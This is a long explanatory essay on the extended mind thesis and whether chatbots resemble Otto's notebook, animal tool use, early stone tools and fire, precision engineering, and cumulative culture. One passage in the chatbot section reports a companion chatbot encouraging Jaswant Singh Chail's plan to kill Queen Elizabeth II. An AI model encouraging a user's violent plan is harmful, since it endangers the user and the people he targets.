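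The example of light shows only that outside things can quickly influence experience, not that they are part of it. However, Clark and Chalmers cannot easily make this reply, because Adams and Aizawa used the same distinction against them. Clark's better answer is that a standing belief may stay the same for years, so it does not need a fast connection, while experience changes constantly. If he is right, the mind extends only to states that do not need a fast connection.

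### Difference instead of parity

An early critic, O'Brien, objected that notebooks and brains store information very differently. On one influential model of the brain, memories can fade gradually and people generalize from them without effort, whereas neither is true of the separate entries in a notebook. Clark replied that such differences may be what makes the notebook useful. According to Wheeler, in *Breaking the Waves*, a second group of defenders, including John Sutton and Richard Menary, started from this reply. They emphasize complementarity, the idea that an outside object can be part of a person's thinking because it does something her brain does badly or not at all.

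In long multiplication, for example, writing on paper keeps the digits in order, while the person supplies the multiplication table. Menary adds that she must also learn rules for handling the symbols, such as where to write each row, and that learning them transforms what she can do. Turing's forgetful clerk is an extreme case of this division of labour.

Wheeler, who is sympathetic to extended cognition, denies that complementarity supports it. Complementarity explains why paper is useful, but defenders of embedded cognition can use the same explanation. They can accept every detail of how people multiply on paper and still say that the thinking happens in the brain while the paper helps. Wheeler thinks this should be our default view, because cognitive scientists have had a lot of success looking for the mind inside the head.

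The philosopher Kim Sterelny proposed in 2010 that we think of minds as scaffolded by outside resources. He thought cases like Otto's were rare extremes, though he did not consider the extended mind thesis false. Resources differ in how much people trust them, how closely people have adapted them to their own needs, and whether people share them. Otto's notebook is private, personal and completely trusted, but most of what people think with, such as maps and libraries, is shared.

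Sterelny argued that thinking can depend on tools without those tools being part of the mind, and he compared it to digestion. People have small teeth and short guts because their ancestors cooked, so human digestion depends on tools, but nobody considers a saucepan part of the stomach. He also pointed out that other people can tamper with anything in a shared space, so trusting it as automatically as we trust our own memories is often unwise.

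### Is a chatbot like Otto's notebook?

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Clark applied the extended mind thesis to generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports his view that such systems can, in principle, be part of their users' thinking. He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning that people should choose which thinking to hand over to AI as carefully as they choose what to let into their own minds. Part of the concern is that relying on a tool can weaken people's ability to work without it.

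Whether a chatbot meets the notebook's conditions depends on what it does and who is using it.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Chatbot answering a factual question | Chatbot finding the user's own saved notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | yes | for heavy users | for heavy users |
| Easy access | yes | usually | usually |
| Automatic endorsement | yes | for some users, often unwisely | reasonable if it returns the notes unchanged |
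| Past endorsement | yes | usually not | yes |

The third condition, that the user automatically accepts what the tool provides, causes the most trouble. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically accept what a language model produces, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". But Clark and Chalmers's condition describes what Otto does, not what he ought to do, so only a user who believes the model's answers without checking them meets it. By that standard, the Turkish students who copied the ordinary chatbot's unreliable answers unchecked would have had a better claim to extended minds than those who checked them.

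Clark could reply that people sometimes check their own memories too, as when they go back to see whether they locked the door. A user would then need to trust the chatbot about as much as a clear memory, and only on subjects where it deserved that trust. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the view of José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, who call such systems "AI extenders" and do not require automatic endorsement. Their view fits careful users better, but it gives up one of the main similarities between the chatbot and Otto's notebook.

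If past endorsement isn't required, Rupert's dilemma applies to far more beliefs. Someone who trusted a chatbot completely would already believe every answer it was going to give her, even on subjects she had never thought about. Otto's notebook contains "53rd Street" whether or not he opens it, but a chatbot may respond differently if she words her question differently, so sometimes there would be no definite answer for her to believe.

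Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can also respond to its user's ideas. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and its replies encouraged him, assuring him that he was well trained and that the plan could work.

Some philosophers therefore think the old categories need changing. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category called "midtended" cognition, between what a person creates by her own intention and what she does through an extended process. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (2025), which Clark himself wrote with White and colleagues, finds that the notebook's conditions fit smart homes and classrooms poorly. These systems learn about people and act in the background, so their users never consult them as Otto consults his notebook.

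In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) gave a language model a notebook of sorts, a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications where it could look up passages before answering questions about his philosophy. They concluded that the model with its store was not itself an extended system.

A chatbot is most like Otto's notebook when it stores what its user has written and returns it unchanged, which is also when it makes the least use of generative AI.

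### What Otto can do, and what others may do to him

Clark and Chalmers agree with Rupert that Otto can find the museum with his notebook and probably can't without it. The achievement claim is therefore true of Otto on either view. But they disagree with Rupert about who or what has the ability.

Otto's notebook can contribute to a narrow ability if it is part of him. Otherwise it gives him only a wide ability, because it is a means that he happens to have with him. Vihvelin holds that exact copies of a person have the same narrow abilities, but on Clark and Chalmers's view a copy of Otto without the notebook would not be an exact copy. Their thesis therefore offers a way around the argument that tools never add narrow abilities, by counting the notebook as part of Otto rather than by giving him new options.

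Where that edge lies could still affect how other people should treat him. Clark and Chalmers ended their paper by suggesting that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. In 2016 the philosophers Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos argued that, if extended cognition is correct, intentionally harming a device that is properly integrated into someone's thinking can be a personal assault, and that the law should recognize this.

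If someone burned Otto's notebook out of spite, it would be absurd for the law to treat this only as property damage, for which they might owe him just the price of some paper. We can see this without the extended mind thesis. Destroying a wheelchair also harms its owner by much more than its price, because of what they can no longer do. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly argues that even if AI systems only support their users' reasoning from outside, anyone who systematically disrupts that support needs a justification in proportion to what the users lose.

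The thesis matters more when someone interferes with the notebook without causing obvious loss. Suppose a stranger secretly changes "53rd" to "51st" while Otto is asleep. According to embedded cognition, Otto will form a false belief when he reads the page. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the stranger has already tampered with his mind, even if Otto never opens the notebook again. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether he would believe the new address. Under the fourth condition he would not, because he never accepted it, but he would still have lost the belief he had.

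This could matter in law, because people have rights over their minds that they do not have over their belongings. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) considers what the thesis would mean for one such right. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, a right against interference with the mind already seems to cover it. If not, legislators can still protect notebooks and similar devices, but they have to decide to do so and say which ones.

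Someone who accepts the thesis might still hesitate to call burning Otto's notebook an assault. If his daughter had photographed every page, he could have a new copy by the afternoon. Destroying the same information in Inga's brain would be a grave crime even if surgeons could restore it just as quickly, because the attacker would have to injure her to reach it.

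## Does anatomy decide who can use tools?

Otto needs hands to write in his notebook, and he needs to understand what he has written. Greek philosophers disagreed about whether hands or understanding came first in humans. In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle reports that Anaxagoras, who lived about a century earlier, thought humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. Aristotle thought they have hands because they are the most intelligent.

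Aristotle argued that it makes more sense to give a flute to someone who can already play than to teach someone who owns one to play. He believed that nature always distributes organs in this way. Hands therefore went to the animal that could do most with them, since a hand is "an instrument for further instruments".

William Ogle, introducing his 1882 translation of Aristotle's *Parts of Animals*, imagines a materialist replying that humans did not get the hand because they were already intelligent. Biologists would agree, because natural selection cannot plan ahead. This refutes Aristotle's explanation, but he could still be right that intelligence came before the hand, since a better hand gives an animal an advantage only if it already does something with its hands.

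Tool use is an imperfect sign of intelligence, but it allows a rough test. If hands were what mattered, we would expect most tool users to have hands and most animals with good hands to use tools.

### Beaks, trunks and a broom

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs and use them to pull grubs from holes. They do this with their beaks, sometimes holding the twig down with a foot. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported an experiment with two captive crows, Betty and Abel. The researchers put food in a small bucket with a handle and stood it at the bottom of a vertical tube, too deep for the birds to reach. At first they offered the crows a hooked piece of garden wire and a straight one. In one trial Abel took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket.

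The researchers then repeated the test with only a straight wire. In the ten trials that counted, Betty got the food nine times, always with a wire she had bent, and Abel got it once, with a wire he had left straight. Betty usually tried the straight wire first. To bend it, she wedged or held one end and pulled the other sideways with her beak.

Betty and Abel had the same kind of beak and the same wire, so anatomy does not explain why only Betty made hooks. How much she understood is less clear. In 2016 Christian Rutz and his colleagues reported that 10 of 18 wild-caught crows bent plant stems in much the same way when making tools, so Betty may have been applying a habit common in her species. But in an experiment by Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery, captive rooks also bent wire into hooks, and rooks are not known to use tools in the wild.

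The sharply curved beak of a Goffin's cockatoo makes it awkward to hold a stick pointing straight ahead, but a captive male called Figaro bit long splinters from a wooden beam and raked in nuts with them. In an aviary on the Tanimbar Islands in Indonesia, where the species comes from, two wild-caught birds made several different wooden tools to open one kind of fruit stone, while the other birds there did not, though they had the same beaks.

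Elephants hold branches in their trunks to swat flies, and some Asian elephants first shorten a branch that is too long. Dolphins have neither hands nor trunks, but some carry sea sponges to protect their snouts while foraging, as Countryfile's *Cow filmed using tool for the first time* mentions. In Shark Bay, Australia, calves mostly learn this from their mothers.

The cow in Countryfile's headline is Veronika, a pet Swiss Brown in an Austrian village. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* describes how Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg studied her use of a deck brush. She lifts the brush with her tongue, grips it in her teeth and scratches herself. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom* reports 70 trials. In them, she used the bristles on the thick skin of her upper body and the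 smooth end on softer parts such as her udder, where she also pushed more gently. Apart from humans, only chimpanzees had consistently been seen using one object for two purposes this way.

A single cow is enough to prove that a cow's body allows this kind of tool use, but not that most cows could learn it. Osuna-Mascaró doubts that Veronika is exceptionally clever. She is 13, far older than most farm cattle get, and her owner has given her sticks and rakes to practise with. If Osuna-Mascaró is right, most cattle lack objects to practise with and time to learn, not the intelligence to use tools.

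### Hands that seldom hold a tool

Biologists have recorded tool use in fewer than 1% of animal genera, and have not recorded it in many animals with grasping hands or feet. Even among the great apes, hand anatomy predicts tool use poorly. A gorilla's thumb is longer in relation to its fingers than a chimpanzee's, yet wild gorillas almost never use tools. Bonobos have much the same hands as chimpanzees and use tools readily in captivity, but wild bonobos rarely use them to get food.

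Kathelijne Koops and her colleagues compared wild chimpanzees with wild bonobos to find out why their tool use differs. The bonobos had about as many opportunities to use tools and to watch others, but young chimpanzees picked up and played with objects more. So the difference may come partly from what interests each species.

Chimpanzee communities also differ in the tools they use. In 2009 Thibaud Gruber and his colleagues drilled holes in logs, filled them with honey and left them for two wild communities in Uganda. At Kanyawara, where chimpanzees often use sticks to get food, most of those that used a tool on the honey chose a stick. At Sonso, where they do not, none used a stick, and they got the honey with their fingers or with sponges of chewed leaves. The two communities belong to the same subspecies, so the difference most likely comes from what each had learned.

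The capuchin monkeys of Serra da Capivara in Brazil come even closer to human toolmaking. They pound stones together and knock off sharp flakes much like those found at early human sites. Their hands can therefore make a cutting tool, but the monkeys do not seem to want one. According to the California Academy of Sciences, they sometimes reuse a broken hammerstone as a new hammer, but researchers never saw them cut or scrape anything with a sharp edge.

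### How a young chimpanzee gets its first stick

If tool use depends on learning, someone or something has to provide the chance to learn. Hand-reared New Caledonian crows start probing with twigs even if they have never seen another bird do so, but young chimpanzees spend years close to their mothers while they learn.

Hernandez-Aguilar and her colleagues (2026) filmed part of this process at Dindefelo in Senegal, using camera traps at 14 places where chimpanzees use sticks to collect ants, termites or algae. In nearly 15 hours of film from 2017 to 2025, they counted 33 occasions when a tool passed from one animal to another. In *Gli scimpanzé a lezione di utensili*, Simms (2026) gives the totals as 19 for ants, 10 for algae and 4 for termites. Most of the tools passed between mothers and their offspring, although by Simms's count a mother gave a tool to her young in only 30% of cases.

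The chimpanzees seldom handed tools to one another. Usually one animal picked up a stick that another had abandoned, or took one while its owner tolerated it. The researchers excluded the abandoned sticks and compared the 30 seconds before each remaining transfer with the 30 seconds after. The animal that lost the stick spent less time using tools and probed less often, while the animal that gained it did more of both and got more mouthfuls.

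Many biologists count behaviour as teaching if the teacher loses something by it and the pupil gets a better chance to learn. Hernandez-Aguilar and her team conclude that the transfers meet this test, and Andrew Whiten, who was not on the team, agrees that the loss to the teacher matters. But an animal that gives up its stick will obviously fish less, and one that receives a stick will fish more. The figures show this loss and this opportunity, but they do not show that youngsters who received more sticks became better at fishing.

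Individual scenes show more clearly what the young might learn. A female called Soukki pushed a stick into an ants' nest and drew her daughter Saisai closer. Saisai pulled out the stick and ate the ants on it. Another female put three baobab fruits beside her son Fotti. A young male smashed one on a rock while Fotti watched, then guided Fotti's hand to another, which Fotti managed to open himself.

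Chimpanzee mothers seem to give their young more help when the task is harder. Washington University's *Chimpanzees more likely to share tools, teach skills when task is complex* compares chimpanzees at Goualougo, in the Republic of Congo, with those at Gombe, in Tanzania. At Goualougo, chimpanzees use several types of tool and make them from particular plants. Mothers there passed on tools about three times as often as mothers at Gombe, although the young asked for them about as often at both sites. One mother split her fishing probe lengthwise, gave her offspring one half and went on fishing with the other.

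### What a body does rule out

Anatomy still affects which tools an animal can use and how well. Veronika used the brush only on the rear half of her body. That is where she most needs it, but also where she can most easily point a brush held in her mouth. A New Caledonian crow has an unusually straight bill and a very wide field of view shared by both eyes, so it can see the tip of a twig while it works. These features may have evolved because the crow's ancestors used tools, or its ancestors may have started using tools because they already had these features.

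An elephant uses its trunk both to grasp and to smell. Preston Foerder and his colleagues gave an elephant called Kandula sticks that he could have used to reach some fruit, but he never did. Later he rolled a large cube under the fruit and stood on it. The researchers suggested that a trunk wrapped round a stick is not free to smell and feel for the food.

Chimpanzees have a precision grip that works but is inefficient. Key (2026) explains in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* that their thumbs are short and lack the separate muscle people use to bend the tip forcefully. An animal that walks on its knuckles also has no good way to carry a sharp stone. Kanzi, a captive bonobo who learned to strike flakes, carried them in his mouth.

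Ageing also changes what a body can do with a tool. *Old age variably impacts chimpanzee engagement and efficiency in stone tool use* followed wild chimpanzees from about the age of 40 to nearly 60 as they cracked nuts with stones. As they aged, they came to the nut-cracking site less often and several became slower, but the decline varied a good deal between animals.

Anaxagoras was wrong if he meant that hands are either necessary or sufficient for skill with tools. Aristotle's view that nature gives hands to clever animals also fails, because crows and dolphins are clever and have no hands. Still, a good hand makes many tools easier to use, and some tools, such as a heavy stone that has to strike another stone accurately, may be impossible to use without something like a hand.

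### The oldest tools and the oldest fires

Archaeologists can date stones and bones, so they can ask whether stone tools or larger brains came first. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3, west of Lake Turkana in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. That is about half a million years older than the oldest known fossils of *Homo*, the genus to which we belong, so the toolmakers probably had brains not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Ancient Stone Tools Force Rethinking of Human Origins* describes how the discovery upset the usual account, in which *Homo* used its larger brain to invent stone tools, and the extra meat it got with them allowed its brain to grow larger still.

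Domínguez-Rodrigo and Alcalá (2016) questioned the date in *3.3-Million-Year-Old Stone Tools and Butchery Traces?*, pointing out that younger material can slide down a slope and become embedded in older sediment. They thought the published evidence was not good enough, but did not rule out toolmaking that early. The excavators replied in 2019 and have since dug a larger area. Key accepts the site, as most reviews now do.

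There is much less doubt about the Oldowan, a simple technology in which the toolmaker holds a stone in one hand and strikes sharp flakes off it with another stone. The oldest Oldowan site, Nyayanga in Kenya, may be 2.9 million years old. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes a newly discovered site, Namorotukunan, with 1,290 stone artefacts in three layers. The layers date from about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years ago, and the tools in all three are much alike, although the local climate became drier over that time. Marks on bones from the middle layer show that some of the flakes were used for butchery.

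A single flake from Namorotukunan could be mistaken for one that a monkey broke off by accident, but collections of flakes from the site differ clearly in shape from those made by monkeys. The toolmakers also struck the stones at suitable angles, though, unlike later knappers, they rarely turned a stone to use its other faces.

Fire is harder to date, partly because people can use a natural fire without being able to start one. Key considers fire use possible from 1.5 million years ago and certain by 780,000 years ago. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) supports dating fire at the South African site to before about 770,000 years ago.

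The oldest evidence of making fire comes from Barnham, in the east of England, and is about 400,000 years old. The Natural History Museum's *Groundbreaking discovery shows humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier* describes a patch of heated clay, flint hand axes that had shattered in the heat, and two small pieces of iron pyrite, which gives off sparks when struck with flint. The team spent four years ruling out a wildfire. The pyrite is the most important find because it is very rare in the area. The archaeologist Nick Ashton says in *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (Metcalfe, 2025) that 36 years of fieldwork there had turned up none before, so somebody probably brought it to the site to light fires.

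The previous oldest evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old and came from France, where late Neanderthal hand axes have marks that look like the result of striking pyrite. *Use it or lose it* criticizes that evidence because nobody found traces of pyrite on the axes, and because the person who made the experimental marks for comparison knew what they were supposed to look like. Barnham is a stronger case because pyrite was found beside a hearth there, though the case rests on two small fragments.

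### Does the plan come before the blow?

In *How Things Shape the Mind* (2013), the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris argues that an Oldowan toolmaker's intention takes shape as she strikes the stone, and that the stone is partly what the intention consists of. Each blow exposes new edges and angles that she could not have foreseen in detail, and she chooses the next blow by looking at and feeling what the last one did. Malafouris therefore rejects the natural assumption that she finished a plan in her head and then carried it out.

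He is surely right about the details. A knapper who planned twenty blows in advance would have to abandon her plan after the first unexpected crack. But she can have a general intention before she touches the stone. At Namorotukunan, Braun and colleagues found far more chalcedony among the tools than in the nearby gravel. Chalcedony is a fine-grained stone that breaks predictably, so the toolmakers apparently had a purpose in mind before they struck the stone and chose it for the way it would break.

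Capuchins in Brazil strike stones and produce sharp edges, but this does not lead them to intend to cut anything.

Malafouris could answer that the toolmakers learned to prefer chalcedony by striking many stones. They very likely did, which makes those stones important to the history of the intention. But the stones a toolmaker learned from are a cause of what she now intends, not a part of it. Adams and Aizawa similarly distinguish what is coupled to a mind from what belongs to it.

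### Did tools make the human body?

In an influential 1960 article, the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that our ancestors began using tools while they were still ape-like, and that the advantages of tools then shaped the hands, teeth, brain and upright posture of their descendants. People had assumed that our ancestors evolved a more or less human body before they discovered tools.

Natural selection could do this without toolmakers passing bodily changes directly to their children. If tools bring in food, individuals whose bodies happen to suit tools tend to eat better and leave more offspring. Their descendants are better at using tools and rely on them more, which strengthens the advantage. The dates limit which changes this could explain.

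| Years ago (approximate) | Tools and fire | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 3.66 million | none known | footprints of upright walkers in Tanzania |
| 3.3 million | Lomekwi tools | small brain, upright walking |
| 2.9 million | first Oldowan tools | large-toothed *Paranthropus* at the same site |
| 2.0–1.8 million | first hand axes, near the end of the period | *Homo erectus*, with smaller teeth and a more modern shoulder |
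| 1.42 million | large hand axes | a hand bone braced against heavy loads |
| 780,000 | clear evidence of fire use | larger brains |
| 400,000 | firemaking, wooden spears | close relatives of modern humans |

Upright walking is the weakest part of Washburn's case, because it is older than any known stone tool. Key suggests that our ancestors might have carried naturally sharp stones or pieces of bone long before they made sharp tools, and that the best walkers would have carried them most easily. He also estimates statistically, from the dates of known sites, that flaked tools began about 3.9 million years ago. But he calls the link with walking conjecture and accepts that it may not have existed.

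People press the thumb hard against the side of the fingers to hold a stone flake. Key cites experiments in which people with stronger grips and longer fingers used stone tools more efficiently and put less stress on their joints. These differences could have affected who ate well. But the human thumb's length relative to the fingers probably dates back to our common ancestor with chimpanzees, so tools did not produce it. The strong muscle that bends the tip of the thumb may be equally old, although toolmaking could have enlarged it later.

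A better candidate is a small projection on the bone at the base of the middle finger, which stops the joint from bending too far back under a heavy load. Chimpanzees lack it, but a *Homo erectus* bone from 1.42 million years ago has it. Large hand axes had appeared more than 300,000 years earlier. Key thinks we cannot yet tell from one bone whether using heavy tools favoured the stronger joint or the joint made those tools practical.

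Chimpanzees throw things, but weakly and with poor aim. In 2013 Neil Roach and his colleagues filmed 20 men, mostly college baseball players, throwing balls with and without braces that restricted their movements. Drawing back the arm stretches the tendons and ligaments around the shoulder, which then recoil and supply about half the energy for the upper arm's very fast rotation. This depends on a flexible waist, a shoulder joint that faces sideways and an upper arm bone with little twist. Roach and his colleagues concluded that all three first appeared together in *Homo erectus* almost two million years ago, and attributed this to hunting by throwing.

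The experiment is good evidence of how people throw, but weaker evidence of why their shoulders evolved. A flexible waist also helps with walking and running. Susan Larson, who has studied the same fossils, reconstructs the *Homo erectus* shoulder as facing further forward, which would have made hard throws more difficult. The oldest known wooden spears are only about 400,000 years old. *Homo erectus* could have thrown stones, but nobody can tell whether a particular stone was thrown.

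In 2016 Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman had volunteers chew raw goat meat and starchy root vegetables while sensors recorded their jaw muscle activity. They estimated that an early human who replaced a third of an all-root diet with meat would have chewed 13% less often and used 15% less force over a year. Slicing the meat and pounding the roots with stone tools saved a further 5% of the chews and 12% of the force. Most of the saving in chews therefore came from eating meat, but sharp stones would have helped people cut that meat from large carcasses.

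This explains how *Homo* could manage with smaller teeth, but not why smaller teeth would have been an advantage. Perhaps large teeth were no longer useful enough to justify the resources needed to grow them. *Paranthropus*, a relative with enormous molars, also complicates the explanation. Researchers found its teeth with the tools at Nyayanga, so it may have made tools and still kept its large teeth.

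Intestines do not fossilize, but the shape of the ribs and pelvis suggests that *Homo erectus* had a shorter gut than its ancestors. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that richer food made the shorter gut possible, and that the energy saved went to a larger brain. In 2011 Ana Navarrete and her colleagues compared 100 mammal species and found no general tendency for large brains to go with small guts.

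The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks the food was cooked. Heat softens food and lets people get more energy from it, so cooks could manage with small teeth and a short gut. Wrangham therefore dates cooking to the origin of *Homo erectus*, nearly two million years ago, but the first certain evidence of fire use is more than a million years younger. *Burn Selection* notes that early fires leave few traces, which may explain the gap. But that review also treats the smaller jaws and shorter gut as the earliest signs of cooking. If these traits are our main evidence that anyone cooked so early, we cannot also count them as separate support for the theory that cooking explains them. Slicing and pounding could have started the same change without fire.

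Wrangham has better evidence that people depend on cooking today. In a German survey of more than 500 people on long-term raw diets, published in 1999, about 30% of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating. They had chosen their diets, so other habits may have contributed. But they also had shops, kitchens and blenders, and a diet that often interrupts fertility even under those conditions would be a serious handicap to people living in the wild.

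### A deficient animal?

The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen would have expected this result. In *Der Mensch* (1940), he described human beings as biologically deficient. They have no fur, claws or fangs, their senses are mediocre, their instincts are unreliable, and their children are helpless for years. Gehlen thought such a creature could not survive in any natural environment, so it had to make an environment that suited it. In his account, technology replaces the organs people lack and strengthens or relieves the ones they have.

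Aristotle reports a similar complaint from his own time, that humans are worse made than other animals because they are barefoot, naked and unarmed. He replied that an animal can never take off its hooves or horns, even to sleep, whereas a human can choose a weapon and put it down again, because the hand can be "talon, hoof, and horn, at will".

Aristotle's reply is a good one, but it assumes that there is something to pick up. Gehlen's theory has a bigger problem with the order of events. An animal that could not survive without technology would have died out before it invented any, so our ancestors must have managed well enough without tools when they first picked up a sharp stone. If Washburn and Zink and Lieberman are even roughly right, small teeth came after the tools that made large ones unnecessary, and Gehlen mistook a result of technology for the reason people needed it.

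People are also better equipped than Gehlen thought. No other animal throws as hard and as accurately, and few can run as far in the heat. He was right that people now depend on technology, but that doesn't mean their bodies were deficient to begin with.

### The body without its tools

This makes the "unaided human body" a less natural starting point than it sounds. Measuring what someone can do without tools is still useful, for instance to a climber deciding what to leave at home, but treating the result as a description of humans before technology is problematic.

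Humans may never have lived in a world without toolmaking. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* found no gap in the dates of African sites between 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago that would suggest toolmakers had lost the skill. Some populations may have managed without stone tools at times. But if the Lomekwi date is right, toolmaking is older than our genus, and every species of *Homo* evolved when at least some of its relatives made tools.

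A hermit crab's soft, coiled abdomen evolved to fit inside an empty snail shell, so recording how quickly a fish eats a crab without its shell would not show that hermit crabs are naturally defenceless. Human bodies are a less extreme case, because upright walking and the proportions of the thumb are probably older than stone tools, and it is still unclear whether tools shaped the throwing shoulder. The teeth and gut are the parts most likely to have been shaped by tools. A person with no knife, fire or pounding stone has to get by with a mouth and stomach that her ancestors could survive with only because they had these things.

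## How do people make things that none of them could make alone?

With some practice, a person can make a stone knife and light a fire in an afternoon, but she could not make a bicycle in a lifetime if she had to start from what lay on the ground. She would need steel, ball bearings and accurate screw threads, the machines that make them, and the machines that make those machines. But people did start from what lay on the ground, so they must have used crude tools to make accurate ones.

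### Flat plates and true screws

A copy is usually a little worse than its original. If a workshop made each new ruler by copying the last one, the errors would add up. Tools improve only if somebody has a method whose product is more accurate than the tools used to make it.

In 1840, the English engineer Joseph Whitworth described a method for making flat metal surfaces, which machine builders need to guide a machine's sliding parts. A worker spreads a thin coloured paste on plate A and rubs the plate against plate B. The paste marks B's high spots, which he scrapes down by hand. He repeats this until the paste marks B evenly. The two plates now match, but they may not be flat, because A may bulge where B is hollow.

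A third plate, C, solves the problem. Let a, b and c be the height of each plate's middle above its edges, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates match when their heights add up to zero, so if every pair matches,

a + b = 0, a + c = 0, b + c = 0

The first two equations make b and c both equal to −a. The third then becomes −2a = 0, so all three plates are flat. They could still share a twist, which the worker can detect by giving one plate a quarter turn. He starts with no flat surface and uses only a scraper, some paste and his eyes.

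Screws present a similar puzzle, because cutting one on a lathe requires another screw. The machinist turns a metal bar while the existing screw moves a cutter along it at a steady rate. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay, for whom Whitworth later worked, made his first screws by pressing a slanted blade against a turning cylinder of soft material. The slant drove the blade along the cylinder, cutting a spiral groove.

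Maudslay could then improve on these screws, partly because a long nut grips many threads at once and averages out their errors. Samuel Smiles, a Victorian biographer of engineers, describes a Maudslay screw whose nut had 600 threads. If the errors in n threads are independent, averaging reduces the error by a factor of √n, or about 24 for 600 threads. Averaging does not help with an error that all the threads share, such as slightly wide spacing. The maker has to find that by checking the screw against a known length.

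Each improvement made others possible. Flat plates guided the lathe's cutter, so the lathe cut better screws. A good screw is also a measuring instrument. If it has 50 threads to the inch, a full turn moves it a fiftieth of an inch, and a hundredth of a turn moves it a five-thousandth. By the 1850s, though nobody's hands had become any steadier, Whitworth had combined flat surfaces and a fine screw in a machine that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch.

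### Stranded explorers

Each step also needed someone who knew how to take it, and machinists learn most of what they know from other people. Researchers use the term cumulative culture for know-how that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that cumulative culture explains how people came to live almost everywhere on Earth. They disagree with Steven Pinker and others, who give most of the credit to people's ability to work out causes and effects and improvise suitable tools.

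Their best-known evidence is the fate of Sir John Franklin's expedition, which sailed from Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage. It had a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, and the crew eventually tried to escape on foot. All 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit had raised their children in the same region for at least 700 years.

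The Inuit knew a great deal that the sailors did not. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow and smell it to check that the seal still used it. He felt out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, laid a tuft of down over the opening, and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. His harpoon had a detachable head on a line of braided sinew. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived on the same island and spent two winters there. He asked the local Netsilik to teach him to hunt seals, make skin clothing and drive dogs, and he and his crew survived.

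The comparison between Amundsen and Franklin is imperfect. Amundsen had only six companions, and hunters who could feed seven people might not have been able to feed the 129 on Franklin's expedition. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's men.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they already knew the region well. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, although they remembered that these existed. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the many fish in their streams. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once and their population grew, so they evidently hadn't abandoned them as useless.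 Their new kayaks were the broad Baffin Island type, not the slim type their neighbours in Greenland used, which suggests that they copied the design instead of reinventing it.

Boyd and colleagues found no convincing case of another species building up skills in this way. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues showed that chimpanzees could learn a task from a trained companion after none of them had solved it in three months. But that was only one step, far fewer than it takes to develop a kayak.

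### How a population forgets

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses a mathematical model to explain how a group could lose skills without an epidemic. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better than the expert through luck or experiment. α is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill, and β is how widely the results vary.

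Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The average of this curve is 0.577β above its peak, and the best of N results is, on average, a further β ln N above that, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a generation's average skill is z, its best member can therefore expect a skill of z + β ln N. The people who copy her will most often reach z + β ln N − α, and their average will be 0.577β higher. Subtracting z gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

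Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying errors pull the average down. A larger population pulls it up, because its best member is likely to be better. The two effects cancel out when ln N = α/β − 0.577, so skill declines if the number of learners is below

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For α = 7 and β = 1, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. If α is 8, it is about 1,674. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the threshold by about 2.7, so a slightly harder skill needs a much larger population to sustain it.

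| Learners | Change per generation, α = 7 | Change per generation, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 300 | −0.72 | −1.72 |

If a population of 4,000 learners shrinks to 1,000, the easier skill keeps improving, but more slowly, while the harder one starts to decay. Henrich thinks something like this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich excluded children and assumed that men and women learned different crafts, so he estimated that any one skill had 800 to 1,000 learners.

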